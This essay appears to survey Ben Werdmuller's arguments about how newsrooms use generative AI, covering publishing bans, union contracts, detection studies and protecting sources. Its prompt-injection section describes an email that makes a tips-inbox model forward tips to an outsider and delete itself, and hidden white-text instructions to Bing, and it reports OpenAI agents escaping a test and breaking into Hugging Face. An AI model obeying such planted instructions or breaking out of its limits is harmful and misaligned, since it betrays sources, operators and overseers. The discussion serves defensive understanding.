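# Ben Werdmuller on how newsrooms should use generative AI

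## Who Ben Werdmuller is, and his 2023 guide to AI in the newsroom

Ben Werdmuller ran technology for two American nonprofit newsrooms between 2022 and 2026 and writes about the web, media and AI on his blog, werd.io. Since 2023 he has argued there that journalists can use generative AI well behind the scenes, but that newsrooms should not publish what it writes. News organisations began seriously considering how to use generative AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a few months, one outlet had to correct dozens of machine-written articles and another had drawn up rules for its staff. Werdmuller wrote his own guide for newsrooms in spring 2023.

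Werdmuller came to news through software. He was building websites for local news in 1995 and later co-founded Elgg, an open-source social networking platform, according to *About Ben Werdmuller*. In March 2022 The 19th (2022), a nonprofit newsroom that covers gender, politics and policy, announced him as its first chief technology officer. His CV says he joined ProPublica, the nonprofit investigative newsroom, in 2023, at first as an interim technical lead on contract. By May 2024, when he wrote *My employer won a Pulitzer*, he was its Senior Director of Technology. He led IT, security and engineering there, a job he has described as being on the business side of the organisation. He is not a journalist, as he pointed out in the same post, and he writes about newsroom AI as someone who has had to choose, secure and maintain the tools.

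Werdmuller left ProPublica on July 30, 2026. In *My next experiment* (2026), he said he would spend a year at Stanford University studying community platforms in news, on the theory that open platforms and protocols can build trust and loyalty among readers. His fellowship there runs from September 2026 to May 2027, according to JSK Fellowships' *John S. Knight Journalism Fellowships names 60th class* (2026).

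Werdmuller's blog is personal. In one post, written while he was at ProPublica, he said that he would help set the organisation's position on AI, but that the post was not that position. Many of his other statements on AI are link posts, which link to someone else's article and add a few sentences of comment. They are weaker evidence of his views than the two longer pieces that most of this section covers.

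Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code from patterns learned in training data. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* (2026) notes that transcription, captioning and translation services run on the same technology as chatbots, so a newsroom that banned generative AI outright would also lose the services it uses to transcribe interviews. A large language model, or LLM, is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are based on LLMs. AI vendors sell access to these models or to products built on them. Usually the model is hosted, meaning it runs on the vendor's servers, so whatever a reporter types or uploads goes there. A local model runs on a computer that the newsroom or the journalist controls.

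### The case against publishing machine-written text

The guide almost certainly dates from May 2, 2023. The blog's archive for that day lists a post by Werdmuller (2023) on how large language models might transform journalism, and the guide mentions content moderators in Nairobi who had "just" voted to unionise. They voted on May 1, as Musau reported in *Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT content moderators in Kenya finally unionise* (2023).

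Werdmuller began *AI in the newsroom* with how the models work. He wrote that an LLM is a probability engine that predicts the next word, much like a phone's autocomplete "on steroids". He concluded that the models do not understand what they produce and cannot reason, so they will sometimes give answers that sound right but are fictional. He cited the Guardian's discovery that ChatGPT had invented entire news articles. He also worried that a model might reproduce copyrighted passages, because vendors had scraped much of the training data from the web without a licence, including from his own site. He added that the data carries the biases of the people who wrote it. For example, a model trained on records of a world where police disproportionately target people of color will repeat the pattern, and users may trust it more because they expect software to be impartial.

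His evidence that this was already going wrong came from CNET, a technology news site that had tested an in-house AI tool by having it write personal finance articles. After an audit, CNET corrected 41 of the 77 articles, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that only a small number needed substantial correction and that the rest had minor faults, such as incomplete company names. Some corrections replaced phrases that were "not entirely original". The news site Futurism, which had broken the story, found that a piece on overdraft fees nearly matched the wording of an earlier Forbes Advisor article. Werdmuller called the episode a disaster and said the articles were riddled with errors, which is a harsh description of all but the worst of them.

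He did not dwell on the human editors CNET had assigned to these articles. CNET said the copied phrases got through because an editor had misused the plagiarism checker or the checker had missed them. When Vice asked about one especially long correction, CNET replied that it was reviewing the articles because "humans make mistakes, too". The whole trial would have met a rule that required only human review, even though the editors missed problems in more than half the articles.

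The technology magazine WIRED had gone further, and Werdmuller adopted almost all of its reasoning. He quoted four points from its policy: AI tools make errors and show bias, their prose is often dull, they may plagiarise by accident, and professional writers should work out for themselves how to express complex ideas. For those reasons, he advised newsrooms not to use AI to generate articles, or even passages within articles otherwise written by people.

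Nieman Lab's *Wired tells readers what it will use generative AI for* (2023) describes WIRED's rules and quotes Gideon Lichfield, then its global editorial director, who called the CNET affair "the accelerant" for the policy. WIRED would not publish text that AI had written or edited, not even a few sentences of boilerplate on how the gene-editing method CRISPR works. The ban covered editorial newsletters but not marketing emails. Staff could ask an AI tool for headlines, social media posts and story ideas, though early tests of the story ideas had produced some false leads and some boring ones. WIRED also ruled out AI images, partly because of pending lawsuits and partly because many photographers earn a living by selling stock pictures.

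Lichfield had worried that the policy was too conservative until he asked ChatGPT which American cities a reporter on predictive policing should visit, then asked for sources. It returned plausible links to local media, but none of them worked. Sarah Scire of Nieman Lab repeated the test with the same result. She then put the questions to a version of Microsoft's Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology and got working links to real outlets. Her best guess was that ChatGPT could not search live and was imitating what a link would look like. The failure was probably due as much to how the product was built as to the model inside it.

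### Prompt injection

Werdmuller's other warning was about prompt injection, a risk for newsrooms that put a chatbot in front of readers or use a model to process what readers send in. An LLM receives its instructions in ordinary language, in the same stream of text as the material it is working on, so someone who controls the material can slip in instructions of their own.

A newsroom might connect a model to its tips inbox and instruct it to summarise each message and forward the urgent ones to an editor. A stranger could then send an email instructing the model to forward the three latest tips to an outside address and delete the stranger's message. The model cannot reliably distinguish the stranger's instructions from the newsroom's, so it may follow them. The example adapts one about a personal email assistant by the software developer Simon Willison, whose post Werdmuller quoted. In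 *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) said he had seen no defence that worked every time. He wrote that filters might stop 95% of attacks, but an attacker would look for the remaining 5%. He did think it would help if the software showed a person each email before sending it.

Willison explained that the harm an attack can do depends on what the model can do. Tricking a tool that only shows its answer to the person who typed the request usually does little harm. The danger comes when the tool can send messages, search files or run code. Werdmuller therefore considered internal uses less risky, as long as a newsroom trusts its staff and keeps unchecked material from the public away from the model.

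### Nine uses inside the newsroom

The second half of the guide is more encouraging. Autocomplete is useful, Werdmuller observed, even to people who would never let it write an essay. He suggested nine jobs for an LLM:

- suggesting headlines
- turning an article into a short explainer or a video script
- transcribing audio and video
- extracting topics, to link stories to archive pages
- finding references to funders that the newsroom must declare
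- suggesting ideas for further reporting
- finding patterns in data from a source
- gauging community sentiment
- summarising large documents

In these jobs, unlike the ones he ruled out, people write and check what the newsroom publishes, with help from the model. Werdmuller repeated the need for checking in an August 2023 essay, saying LLMs could speed up some mundane tasks if users carefully checked the work. He made one large exception for confidential material, which he thought newsrooms should keep off commercial hosted models even for internal work.

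The line is less clear than he made it sound. An explainer that a model has condensed from an article is machine-written text that readers will see, and WIRED's policy would have barred it unless a writer started again from scratch. Three of the nine jobs are also hard to reconcile with his condition about outside material, because reader comments, a source's data and large documents are mostly text from outside the newsroom. Willison's post describes how the researcher Mark Riedl added a line in white text on a white background to his own web page, asking Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert, and Bing did. A company handing over documents to reporters could try the same trick on the software that summarises them.

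The jobs also differ in how easy the results are to check. An editor who knows the story can judge a suggested headline at a glance, and a reporter can compare a doubtful line of transcript with the recording. A search for funders is harder to check because the main worry is that the model left out a name, and the output doesn't show what is missing. Summaries and searches for patterns in data have the same problem. Werdmuller wrote that internal use carried no risk of publishing a falsehood unchecked. That is true only if somebody checks the output, and for about a third of the jobs on his list, checking means redoing much of the original work.

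### Four kinds of risk

Ten months later, by then at ProPublica, Werdmuller returned to the subject with less certainty. In *Exploring AI, safely* (Werdmuller, 2024), published on March 13, he sorted his concerns into four groups and gave a personal answer to each.

The first was the effect on the people whose work trained the models. He thought AI would "undoubtedly" make it harder for many people to earn a living, and that this had already begun. In the guide, he had said that AI would not be the job-destroyer some predicted. The two statements are just about compatible, but he now put more emphasis on the harm to people's livelihoods.

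He saw no way to force an LLM's output to be truthful or its biases to be explicit. He thought the best hope was well-chosen source material and, above all, good training for users. (The Guardian has since made AI training mandatory for all its staff, according to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*.) He also broadened his rule to cover customer-support bots as well as articles, saying he would never let generative AI produce anything that left the organisation. He now described internal use as only "a bit safer".

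The third group was privacy and trust in vendors. He leaned towards local models and towards cloud services whose data handling an organisation could verify and control, but conceded that a self-hosted server is not necessarily safer. The last group was legal, and concerned what would happen to an organisation that had adopted an AI service if the pending lawsuits against OpenAI and others succeeded. He guessed that vendors would suffer more than their customers, but said he was not a lawyer and settled on waiting to see.

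Werdmuller's overall conclusion was "I don't know!" He described himself as a lifelong early adopter who was trying not to reject AI entirely, and he was then using ChatGPT as a motivational writing partner. He proposed to watch which tools staff were already adopting on their own and to look for a tolerable balance among ethics, legal and privacy needs, and usefulness.

### The guide in 2026

The claim that LLMs cannot reason is now wrong. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That score was enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. This is reasoning in any sense that matters to a newsroom, and the phrase "autocomplete on steroids" is no longer much use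 to an editor who wants to know what LLMs can do.

Less of Werdmuller's advice depended on that claim than the guide's opening suggests. His complaint about dull prose did depend on it, and that complaint has aged worst. Fast Company Middle East has published an argument that a large share of news reports need only competent prose, and that reporters will become operators of writing bots. His complaint about errors is weaker now but still applies. Even a model that reasons well has no access to what a source said on the phone yesterday unless somebody provides it, and when errors are rarer, a tired editor is more likely to miss each one.

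Prompt injection comes from mixing instructions with data, and it never had much to do with whether models can reason. In 2023 Willison could still break GPT-4 after some experimentation, even though it was a stronger model with a separate channel for the developer's instructions. Letting newsroom software send email or search files makes a successful attack more dangerous, however capable the model is. The worries about copyright and confidential material likewise concern where text comes from and where it goes.

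The remaining reason for keeping AI text out of the news is accountability, which is the one most people would now give. It supports only part of Werdmuller's rule. Poynter's template policy in *Our use of artificial intelligence in journalism* (2025) makes journalists responsible for everything a newsroom publishes, but allows chatbot answers that nobody reviews beforehand, so long as editors build in safeguards and monitor the tool. An organisation can be accountable for words that no person wrote, so a ban on machine-written text needs a further reason. Werdmuller's sources offer two. WIRED believes that writing is part of a journalist's thinking, and in CNET's experience, editors are poor at catching faults in fluent copy they did not write. The CNET evidence is stronger, though it comes from one site and one early tool.

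Werdmuller seems to have changed his mind about using AI to summarise. In *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind*, Werdmuller (2024) linked in July 2024 to an essay of the same title by Gerben Wierda, who writes about IT strategy. Wierda argued, in a passage that Bjarnason also quoted, that summarising a text requires understanding it, and that ChatGPT only shortens text. *Worth Reading* (2024), a post on the blog ipSpace, concluded that the shorter version may miss the significant parts. Werdmuller agreed in a three-sentence comment, comparing the output to an easy-reader edition with the odd error. He warned newsrooms that wanted AI to generate takeaways from articles that there was a "huge chance" it would miss the main points.

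This is less of a reversal than it looks, because the 2023 list recommended summaries of large documents for a reporter's own use, while the 2024 comment was about takeaways from finished articles, which readers would presumably see. Oddly, the use he warned against is easier to check. The reporter who wrote the article can tell in a minute whether the takeaways are right, while there may be nobody in the newsroom who has read the 3,000 pages a source has just delivered.

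Wierda's premise is out of date, as is the autocomplete comparison, and today's models are surely better at finding the main point of a report than the ChatGPT he was writing about. Newsrooms already treat the task as routine. FAVS News' *AI Policy* lists summarising articles next to transcribing interviews, though this is little evidence that the summaries are accurate. Better reasoning also only partly helps, because what matters in a document often depends on what the reporter already knows. A dull line on page 312 may be the story because it contradicts an interview from last week. A summary is therefore a reasonably safe way to decide which pages to read first, but a bad basis for deciding that a file contains no story.

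## AI-written news, bans on it, and readers' trust

In 2023, Werdmuller advised against publishing AI text. Between 2024 and 2026, he commented on how three publications approached AI. He liked the way Semafor used it, disliked Henry Blodget's AI newsroom, and praised the magazine Current Affairs for writing limits on AI into its union contract. He made each judgment in a link post of a few paragraphs, so his positions are clearer than his reasons for them.

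### Semafor Signals and Blodget's newsroom

Semafor, a news site, launched Signals in February 2024. Each Signals item is a set of links on one story with context from an editor, and AI helps the editors gather the material. In *Semafor reporters are going to curate the news with AI*, Werdmuller (2024) thought the newsroom tool was new but the product was not. He liked the use of AI to give journalists more information, so that they could write things they might not have managed otherwise. He contrasted this with using AI to replace journalists or "churn out content at speed".

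Werdmuller wrote on the day The Verge reported the launch, before anyone could know whether the tool found better sources than an editor with a search engine. The software also has some influence over the story, because an editor who writes every word of a Signals item can still miss an important article that the search did not return.

Blodget, a co-founder of Business Insider, went much further. He publishes Regenerator, which The Rebooting describes as a stripped-down Substack newsletter. In April 2025 he unveiled a "native-AI newsroom" for it, staffed entirely by different ChatGPT personalities, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Business Insider’ Co-Founder Creates AI Employee—Then Harasses Her*. Blodget told one of them, Tess, that she looked great, after apologising in case the remark was unprofessional. ChatGPT, replying as Tess, thanked him for his grace and respect.

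Werdmuller (2025), in *Building our "native-AI newsroom"*, said Blodget's project with virtual journalists was not "a positive use of AI". He objected to the exchange with Tess and to Blodget's excitement that his virtual journalists were available around the clock. He remarked that work/life balance and employment law don't apply when your staff is "an army of sycophantic software agents". He considered the project a tone-deaf experiment and noted that Blodget ended by saying he preferred human journalists.

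In both objections, Werdmuller was worried about how an employer might come to think of employees, not about whether the articles were accurate or how readers would respond to them. The post is therefore weak support for a rule about what newsrooms should publish, though it helps explain why he later welcomed a rule from a union.

### What Current Affairs agreed to

In October 2026, Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of the small left-wing politics and culture magazine Current Affairs, published *Why We’re Banning AI*. In it, the magazine committed itself to "remaining handmade" and urged readers to make sure that every publication they support does the same. Robinson wanted workers to use technology to help them, and he did not want employers to use it to replace them. He also did not want readers to get things that look like a person's genuine thoughts but are the product of "disembodied mathematical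 formulas".

Werdmuller (2026), in *Current Affairs says it's banning AI*, pointed out that the word "banning" overstates the magazine's policy. By his account, its journalists may use AI in their work, but they may not write or illustrate their pieces with it. He found this entirely reasonable, and it is close to what he had recommended in 2023.

Other unions have settled for looser wording. At the New Republic, staff may use generative AI as "a complementary tool in editorial work" but not as "a primary tool" for creating that work, according to MediaPost. A writer there could probably keep a paragraph that a chatbot had drafted, and the union and management could disagree about when a tool becomes primary. A flat ban on writing with AI leaves less to argue about, though someone will still have to decide whether it covers a chatbot's rewording of one sentence.

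Werdmuller thought the limits would help the magazine with readers' trust, quality and job security. He argued that readers can rely on real people having produced the work and applied editorial judgment to it. The contract makes that promise more believable than an editor's word alone, because the staff have their own reasons to complain if management breaks it. The contract helps less with outside contributors, who can also pitch to the magazine. Management can promise to reject AI text from anyone, but freelancers are not party to a union contract, and the staff don't see them write.

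He argued that the magazine is now "structurally incapable" of publishing at high volume or speed, so it has to concentrate on quality. He is right about volume and speed, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a publication can be slow and mediocre. Badly paid people were also filling websites with hasty articles long before ChatGPT. The ban removes one temptation, which may never have been very strong at a small magazine of essays.

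The claim about jobs needs the most qualification. Journalists at the Seattle Times picketed their own paper on September 30, 2026, even though the company had already agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories. Their union said that copy editors and photographers, among others, still had no protection, according to Kaste's *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (2026). A ban on AI-written articles mostly protects writers. Current Affairs' rule also covers illustrators, but its staff may still use AI for other tasks, and research and transcription are jobs too. Protecting staff from layoffs takes a clause that specifically covers layoffs. The union at TIME won protections against AI job losses in May 2026, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY–represented journalists at TIME win new contract* (2026).

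### Whether the magazine can back out

Werdmuller was most excited that the limits are part of a contract with the workforce, so "there's no way to back out". He did not mention how long the contract runs, and union contracts expire. TIME's lasts three years, as does the one described in Editor and Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*. If Current Affairs signed for a similar period, its ban will be up for negotiation around 2029.

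When the contract expires, the ban would generally stay in force during negotiations, because American labour law generally requires an employer to keep existing working conditions while it bargains over a new contract. But management could propose dropping the ban, and if talks reached a genuine deadlock, it could usually impose its final offer. The two sides could also agree to change the clause at any time, for instance if the magazine ran short of money and both preferred AI illustrations to redundancies. Readers would have no say in that decision, although the ban exists partly for their benefit.

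A union contract is still much harder to abandon than a policy, which an editor can quickly rewrite. Journalists at Politico won an arbitration case over AI tools that the company had introduced unilaterally. NABET-CWA's *Fighting Back Against AI “Slop”* calls it one of the first major American rulings to enforce AI protections in a union contract. That is a union's description, but the case shows that unions can enforce such clauses.

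Management at the Sacramento Bee calls its AI tool a "writing partner", but reporters say the company is using it to produce stories under their bylines without disclosure or consent, according to the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*. The union at EdSource, a nonprofit that covers education in California, has demanded the right to take bylines off such stories, as Columbia Journalism Review reported. Getting these terms can take years, and ProPublica's journalists walked out for a day over a contract that was to cover AI. Werdmuller would have been right to say that Current Affairs can't back out of the contract on its own before it expires.

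### The flood he predicted

Werdmuller had expected publications to need something like this since late 2023. In *The web floods*, his contribution to Nieman Lab's predictions for 2024, he forecast that more for-profit newsrooms and thousands of marketers would publish AI content to cut costs and gain page views. This would make search engines less useful, and Google would answer questions with its own models instead of sending people to websites. Bots would crowd social media too.

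Newsrooms that depended on readers arriving from search or social media would then lose those readers. He expected that the newsrooms that survived would be those that report deeply and have direct ties to a community, and thought these were more likely to be small nonprofits whose members pay because they want the journalism to exist. Some already had "street teams" of volunteers who reached out to groups they belonged to.

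This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on AI text being bad. If anyone can produce a competent article for almost nothing, a competent article will no longer bring in many readers, and this becomes more true as models improve. Werdmuller also relied on claims that AI text would be bland and that software could not do certain things, such as follow leads or create truly original work. Those claims depend on the state of the technology in 2023.

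Werdmuller has kept to the part of the prediction about community. In his *Nieman Lab's Predictions for Journalism 2026*, he picked out an essay by Tracie Powell of The Pivot Fund, who argued that communities, not influencers, algorithms or corporate platforms, will save journalism. He said she had "a strong point to make". On August 13, 2026, he wrote about Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit behind the radio station WBEZ and the Chicago Sun-Times, which is building a social network for the city. He opened *Chicago's social network is a huge bet for news* with "Forget AI", because this project was what excited him most in news technology. He was about to start a fellowship on community platforms, so he is hardly neutral about their prospects.

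The best evidence on how much news is written with AI comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Maryland. The team collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between June 15 and September 15, 2025, and ran each one through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9% in all.

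Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so the detector's reliability matters. They tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody was writing with ChatGPT, and it wrongly flagged five. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be false alarms. GPTZero, a rival detector, matched 98% of Pangram's "human" labels in a test sample but only 78% of its AI labels. The researchers attribute most of that gap to how the two programs treat mixed text. The 9% figure is probably about right as the share of articles with some AI wording, but it doesn't show how much a reporter contributed to a mixed one.

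AI text was far more common at smaller papers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of their articles, compared with 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000. Weather stories had the highest rate of any topic, but automating forecasts is fairly harmless. More worryingly, Pangram flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, compared with 8% of those in English. Werdmuller had argued that AI cannot speak for communities that are scarce in its training data, and readers of non-English articles seem to be getting the most AI text. Machine translation by the newspapers might explain part of the difference, though when the researchers translated a sample of English articles, the detector usually became less likely to flag them.

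The researchers also checked facts by hand in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one invented claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. The errors included made-up quotes and wrong dates. AI may not explain the whole gap, because AI text is concentrated at small papers, which may have few editors and might print more mistakes whoever wrote the articles.

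The study is good evidence that newspapers began publishing AI text in quantity, as Werdmuller predicted. It is poor evidence of a flood, since people wrote nine in ten of the articles and the study leaves out the marketers and content sites that he expected to produce much of the AI text. It also has no figures on traffic, income or closures, so it cannot show whether newsrooms with AI text are losing readers or whether those with close community ties are keeping them, which was the part of the forecast that newsrooms could act on. The small local papers that ought to have the closest ties are also printing the most AI text, which at least complicates his prediction about which newsrooms will keep their readers.

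### What readers accept

*Explain how you use (or don't use) AI*, by Trusting News, reports survey results on audience attitudes to AI in newsrooms. Trusting News trains journalists to earn trust. In early 2025, 30% of the people it surveyed said newsrooms should never use AI. In its latest surveys, about 20% said so, while 72% of a representative sample said newsrooms should use AI only if they set clear ethical guidelines, up from somewhat over 60%.

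Trusting News gives no sample sizes, but a ten-point shift is probably not all noise. However, the question covers every use of AI from transcription to whole articles, and few people will object to clear ethical guidelines. Werdmuller could cite the 72% in support of his rule, but so could an editor whose rule allows publishing AI drafts.

Readers respond much more coldly when surveys ask about AI writing. Russell and colleagues cite a survey in which 19% of people were comfortable with mostly AI-made news and 30% with a mixture. One Man and His Blog's *The siren song of AI scale* gives a figure of 12%, and falling, for AI-written news. The number depends on the wording, but readers do seem to care about Werdmuller's distinction between using AI to help and using it to write. The surveys don't measure how many people would cancel a subscription over AI-written news.

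Readers also rarely notice AI text unless someone tells them, and they trust an article less once they know, which gives publishers a reason not to disclose it. Russell and colleagues looked at 200 articles that Pangram had flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy and two had public bans. The flagged article at either of those two papers could be a false positive, so this doesn't prove that either broke its ban. It does suggest that a public ban depends on enforcement, where the union at Current Affairs is an advantage.

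### When an editor checks the draft

Glenn Kessler, who spent nearly 15 years rating politicians' claims for the Washington Post, makes the case for publishing AI drafts. He announced Sourcebase News on October 28, 2026, in *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line* (Kessler, 2026), with the Pulitzer Prize-winning reporter Ron Suskind as his partner. They call their approach "AI on a leash". Most of it would not trouble Werdmuller. Reporters will apply the Semafor idea to investigations, using AI to search huge collections of documents, following its citations back to the originals, and writing the stories themselves. One of the first stories came from Marilyn W. Thompson, who found, in files that were already public, a little-noticed FBI investigation into threats against Jeffrey Epstein's victims.

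The disagreement is over a daily morning report on Donald Trump's late-evening posts on his social network, Truth Social. AI will write the first draft, drawing on an archive that includes 7,000 videos and 34,000 posts. A human editor will verify the claims, add context and decide what to publish. Kessler expects this to create jobs for journalists, and he promises to link to the evidence and correct mistakes.

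That is a very favourable case for accuracy, because the source is a handful of short public posts and the editor can check the draft against them. CNET's editors had a harder job, since an explainer on overdraft fees has no single original to compare it to. Context from the archive is also harder to check. An editor can confirm that Trump said something in 2011 but will not easily notice that the system missed a more telling remark from 2015. The editor also has to keep checking thoroughly after months of daily drafts. The introduction to the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which draws on 20 media managers, describes human oversight as "increasingly under pressure".

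RuntimeWire, an American technology outlet that Ryan Merket founded in May 2026, gives its AI a good deal of freedom. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026), first published by the Reuters Institute in October, describes how RuntimeWire beat WIRED by three hours to a story about OpenAI's AI agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Merket spotted the disclosure in a live transcript from a security conference and fed it into his system. The software checked it against official materials and earlier incident records, Merket decided it was news, and the first version went up about six minutes later.

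That counts against Werdmuller's 2023 list of things AI can't do, because checking a tip against the record is a good part of following a lead. It doesn't refute the list, since a person found the tip, the information was already public, and nobody at RuntimeWire had to persuade a frightened source to talk.

Merket puts his own name on every article and says he is responsible for fixing any errors. But he also sees it as part of his editorial job to decide what the system may publish automatically, so his byline does not guarantee that he read the article first. Emilio Salmeri, who runs the Italian site Redazione Zero, accepts the same responsibility but approves no stories before publication. Robinson's complaint about text that only looks like a person's thoughts applies fairly well to a byline on an article that its named author may not have read. It applies much less to Sourcebase's morning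 report, where an editor works on every edition and the founders have publicly explained how they make it.

An editor's check can therefore address Werdmuller's worry about errors when the material is short, public and easy to compare with the draft. Publishing the checked draft would still break his 2024 rule that nothing generative AI produces should leave the organisation, and the check does little about his worry over volume. Kessler also worries about volume. He wrote that the news business does not need another technology for producing endless plausible prose, and he has limited the AI drafts to one report a day, though his announcement does not rule out Sourcebase adding more.

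## AI at ProPublica and the protection of sources

In *Forget ChatGPT*, a September 2024 blog post, Werdmuller wrote that ProPublica's journalists shouldn't use hosted services like ChatGPT unless they were examining public data, because the services might leak information that identifies a source. He called local models "a huge part of the future" for ProPublica. The post linked to a Nature article about researchers who run small models on their laptops, and Werdmuller compared a newsroom's needs to those of scientists who can't send confidential patient data to a company like OpenAI.

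Werdmuller stated the rule in a single sentence and didn't say whether ProPublica had written it down. But he was running the organisation's IT and security at the time, so that sentence is better evidence of ProPublica's practice than most of his posts about AI.

ProPublica has used AI on data that clearly passes the test. In early 2025, Senator Ted Cruz released a database of more than 3,400 National Science Foundation grants that he considered "woke". Charles Ornstein wrote in *Dispatches* that reporters used AI to examine it. Cruz had published the list himself, so there was no source to expose.

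### What a promise not to train leaves open

Werdmuller's 2023 guide had already made an exception for confidential material. In a post from the same year, *AI and privacy*, he warned that when a familiar service adds generative AI, it is almost certainly sending its users' data to an AI service. The data might cross borders or end up in a training set. A reporter whose note-taking app has added a summary button can therefore send an interview to an AI vendor without meaning to. He noted that companies like Google barred their staff from sending sensitive data to AI services, and advised his readers to do the same.

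AI vendors now usually promise paying customers that they won't train models on their data. Werdmuller argued that this promise was not enough in *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems*. He wrote the piece in July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a badly isolated test and broke into a database at the AI company Hugging Face. A customer's material still reaches the vendor's servers, and the vendor may log it for a long time. An employee could then read it, a hacker could steal it, a court could order the vendor to hand it over, or the vendor itself could misuse it.

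As evidence for that last risk, he cited Uber, which he said had breached at least one journalist's privacy and considered hiring an opposition research firm. He asked why anyone should expect AI vendors to be more ethical. The question is fair, but Uber's behaviour is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic treat their customers' files.

The point about subpoenas is much stronger because it holds even if no one misbehaves. A newsroom that receives a subpoena can hire lawyers and fight to protect its source. If the subpoena goes to the vendor, a company that never promised the source anything gets to decide first whether to fight, and the newsroom may not find out in time to object.

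### Three protections

Werdmuller considers a zero-data-retention contract the minimum for sensitive material. The vendor agrees not to keep what the newsroom sends, or the model's reply, after answering. If the vendor complies, there is no log for an employee to browse, a hacker to steal later or a court to demand. However, the vendor's machines still have to process the text, and someone who controls them at that moment could copy it. The newsroom also can't easily check that the vendor has deleted anything. A company can sign the contract in good faith and still keep records because an engineer misconfigured a server.

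Confidential computing protects the text while the model processes it. The model runs in an isolated part of the server, where the processor encrypts the memory so that the company operating the machine can't read it. Before sending anything, the user's software can request a signed statement from the hardware identifying the program running there, and refuse to connect if the program isn't the expected one.

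Confer, an open source chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, takes this approach. It is designed to make users' data unreadable to the operator, hackers and police, according to Goodin (2026) in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?* explains that people with the technical knowledge can check that the server is running the published code. Most reporters lack that knowledge and would have to rely on someone else's check. They would also have to trust the chip's maker, because a flaw in the hardware could expose everything. The foundation, which advises journalists on digital security, adds that Confer's free version may decline some questions, including ones that would be censored in China.

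With a local model, no outside company has a copy to lose or hand over, but the newsroom's own computers become the weak point. In January 2026, the same foundation reported that the FBI had raided the home of a Washington Post journalist and seized her phone and two laptops. It called such raids extremely rare. A local model would not have protected files on those laptops. Disk encryption would help, mainly if the machine was switched off or she hadn't yet typed in her password.

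Werdmuller wrote that confidential computing and, ultimately, local models are "the only real way to be sure" that nobody can access a newsroom's information. "Nobody" is too strong, but both do shut out the people at the vendor, which is most of what worried him in that post.

### A leaked file and a public dataset

Suppose a reporter investigating a chain of nursing homes has a public dataset of state inspection results and 400 internal emails a nurse leaked to her. Under Werdmuller's rule, she can upload the inspection results to a hosted model and ask which homes were repeatedly short of staff. The vendor would learn almost nothing that isn't already public, except that someone at her newsroom is interested in nursing homes.

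One of the emails went to only six people, so its text would help the chain work out who leaked it, even with the nurse's name removed. If the reporter uploads the emails through an ordinary business account, the chain's lawyers could try to subpoena the vendor's logs, and a promise not to train on the emails wouldn't stop them. With a zero-data-retention contract, there should be no logs to hand over, but she has to trust the vendor to honor it. With confidential computing, the vendor shouldn't be able to read the emails at all. If she uses a local model, the vendor never receives them, and the lawyers would have to seek them from the newsroom.

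It gets harder when she combines the two. Suppose the emails name three homes where managers falsified staffing records, and she asks the hosted model for the inspection results for those three. Every figure she wants is public, but her question reveals part of the leak. The rule as Werdmuller stated it depends on whether the data are public, so it seems to allow this. She would be safer asking the hosted model for results from all the homes and picking out the three herself, or doing the whole job on a local model.

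### What local models cost

The most obvious drawback of local models is quality. The Media Copilot, a newsletter on AI and the media, says that a local model may be less powerful than an online one, and that tailoring one takes a little programming experience. It still recommends local models for a journalist working with data in Myanmar, where the junta might be monitoring the internet or blocking ChatGPT.

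A smaller model is good enough for many newsroom jobs. In *Private, Free, and Powerful*, a guide to local AI, a researcher who has built newsroom tools reports that small models can search for documents, label data and extract information from images. They are probably worse than larger models at noticing when a memo contradicts a letter 2,000 pages later. Awkwardly, Werdmuller's rule lets a reporter use the strongest model on a public spreadsheet but only a weaker one on the leaked file that may contain the story.

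Running models locally takes less money and skill than it used to. Free programs such as LM Studio and GPT4All let people download models and run them offline. A workshop in May at Dataharvest (2026), a conference for investigative journalists, covered which hardware to buy and which models suit which tasks, and required no previous knowledge. Its organisers pointed out that running models locally can also save on vendors' charges when there are many documents to process.

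Keeping the machines secure is harder. Werdmuller conceded in March 2024 that a self-hosted server isn't necessarily safer than a vendor's. He didn't repeat this in the July 2026 post, but it soon looked relevant. Digital Matters' *Local AI Agent Security* (2026) describes a flaw in Nvidia software, disclosed by security researchers that August, that let an ordinary web page reach and tamper with a model on the user's own computer. A large vendor employs people full-time to find and fix such flaws. ProPublica has engineers who can do some of this work, but a newsroom of eight people probably has nobody who can.

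In *Fooling a chatbot into breaking its rules is easier than you think*, Martin Shelton of the Freedom of the Press Foundation describes a compromise that would suit most reporters. He finds AI transcription very useful and doesn't want to go back to spending four hours typing up a one-hour interview. But he would never put some sensitive conversations into these services, and he may process those offline. This is close to Werdmuller's rule, except that Shelton sorts material by how sensitive it is instead of by whether it is public.

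### The Lenfest fellowships

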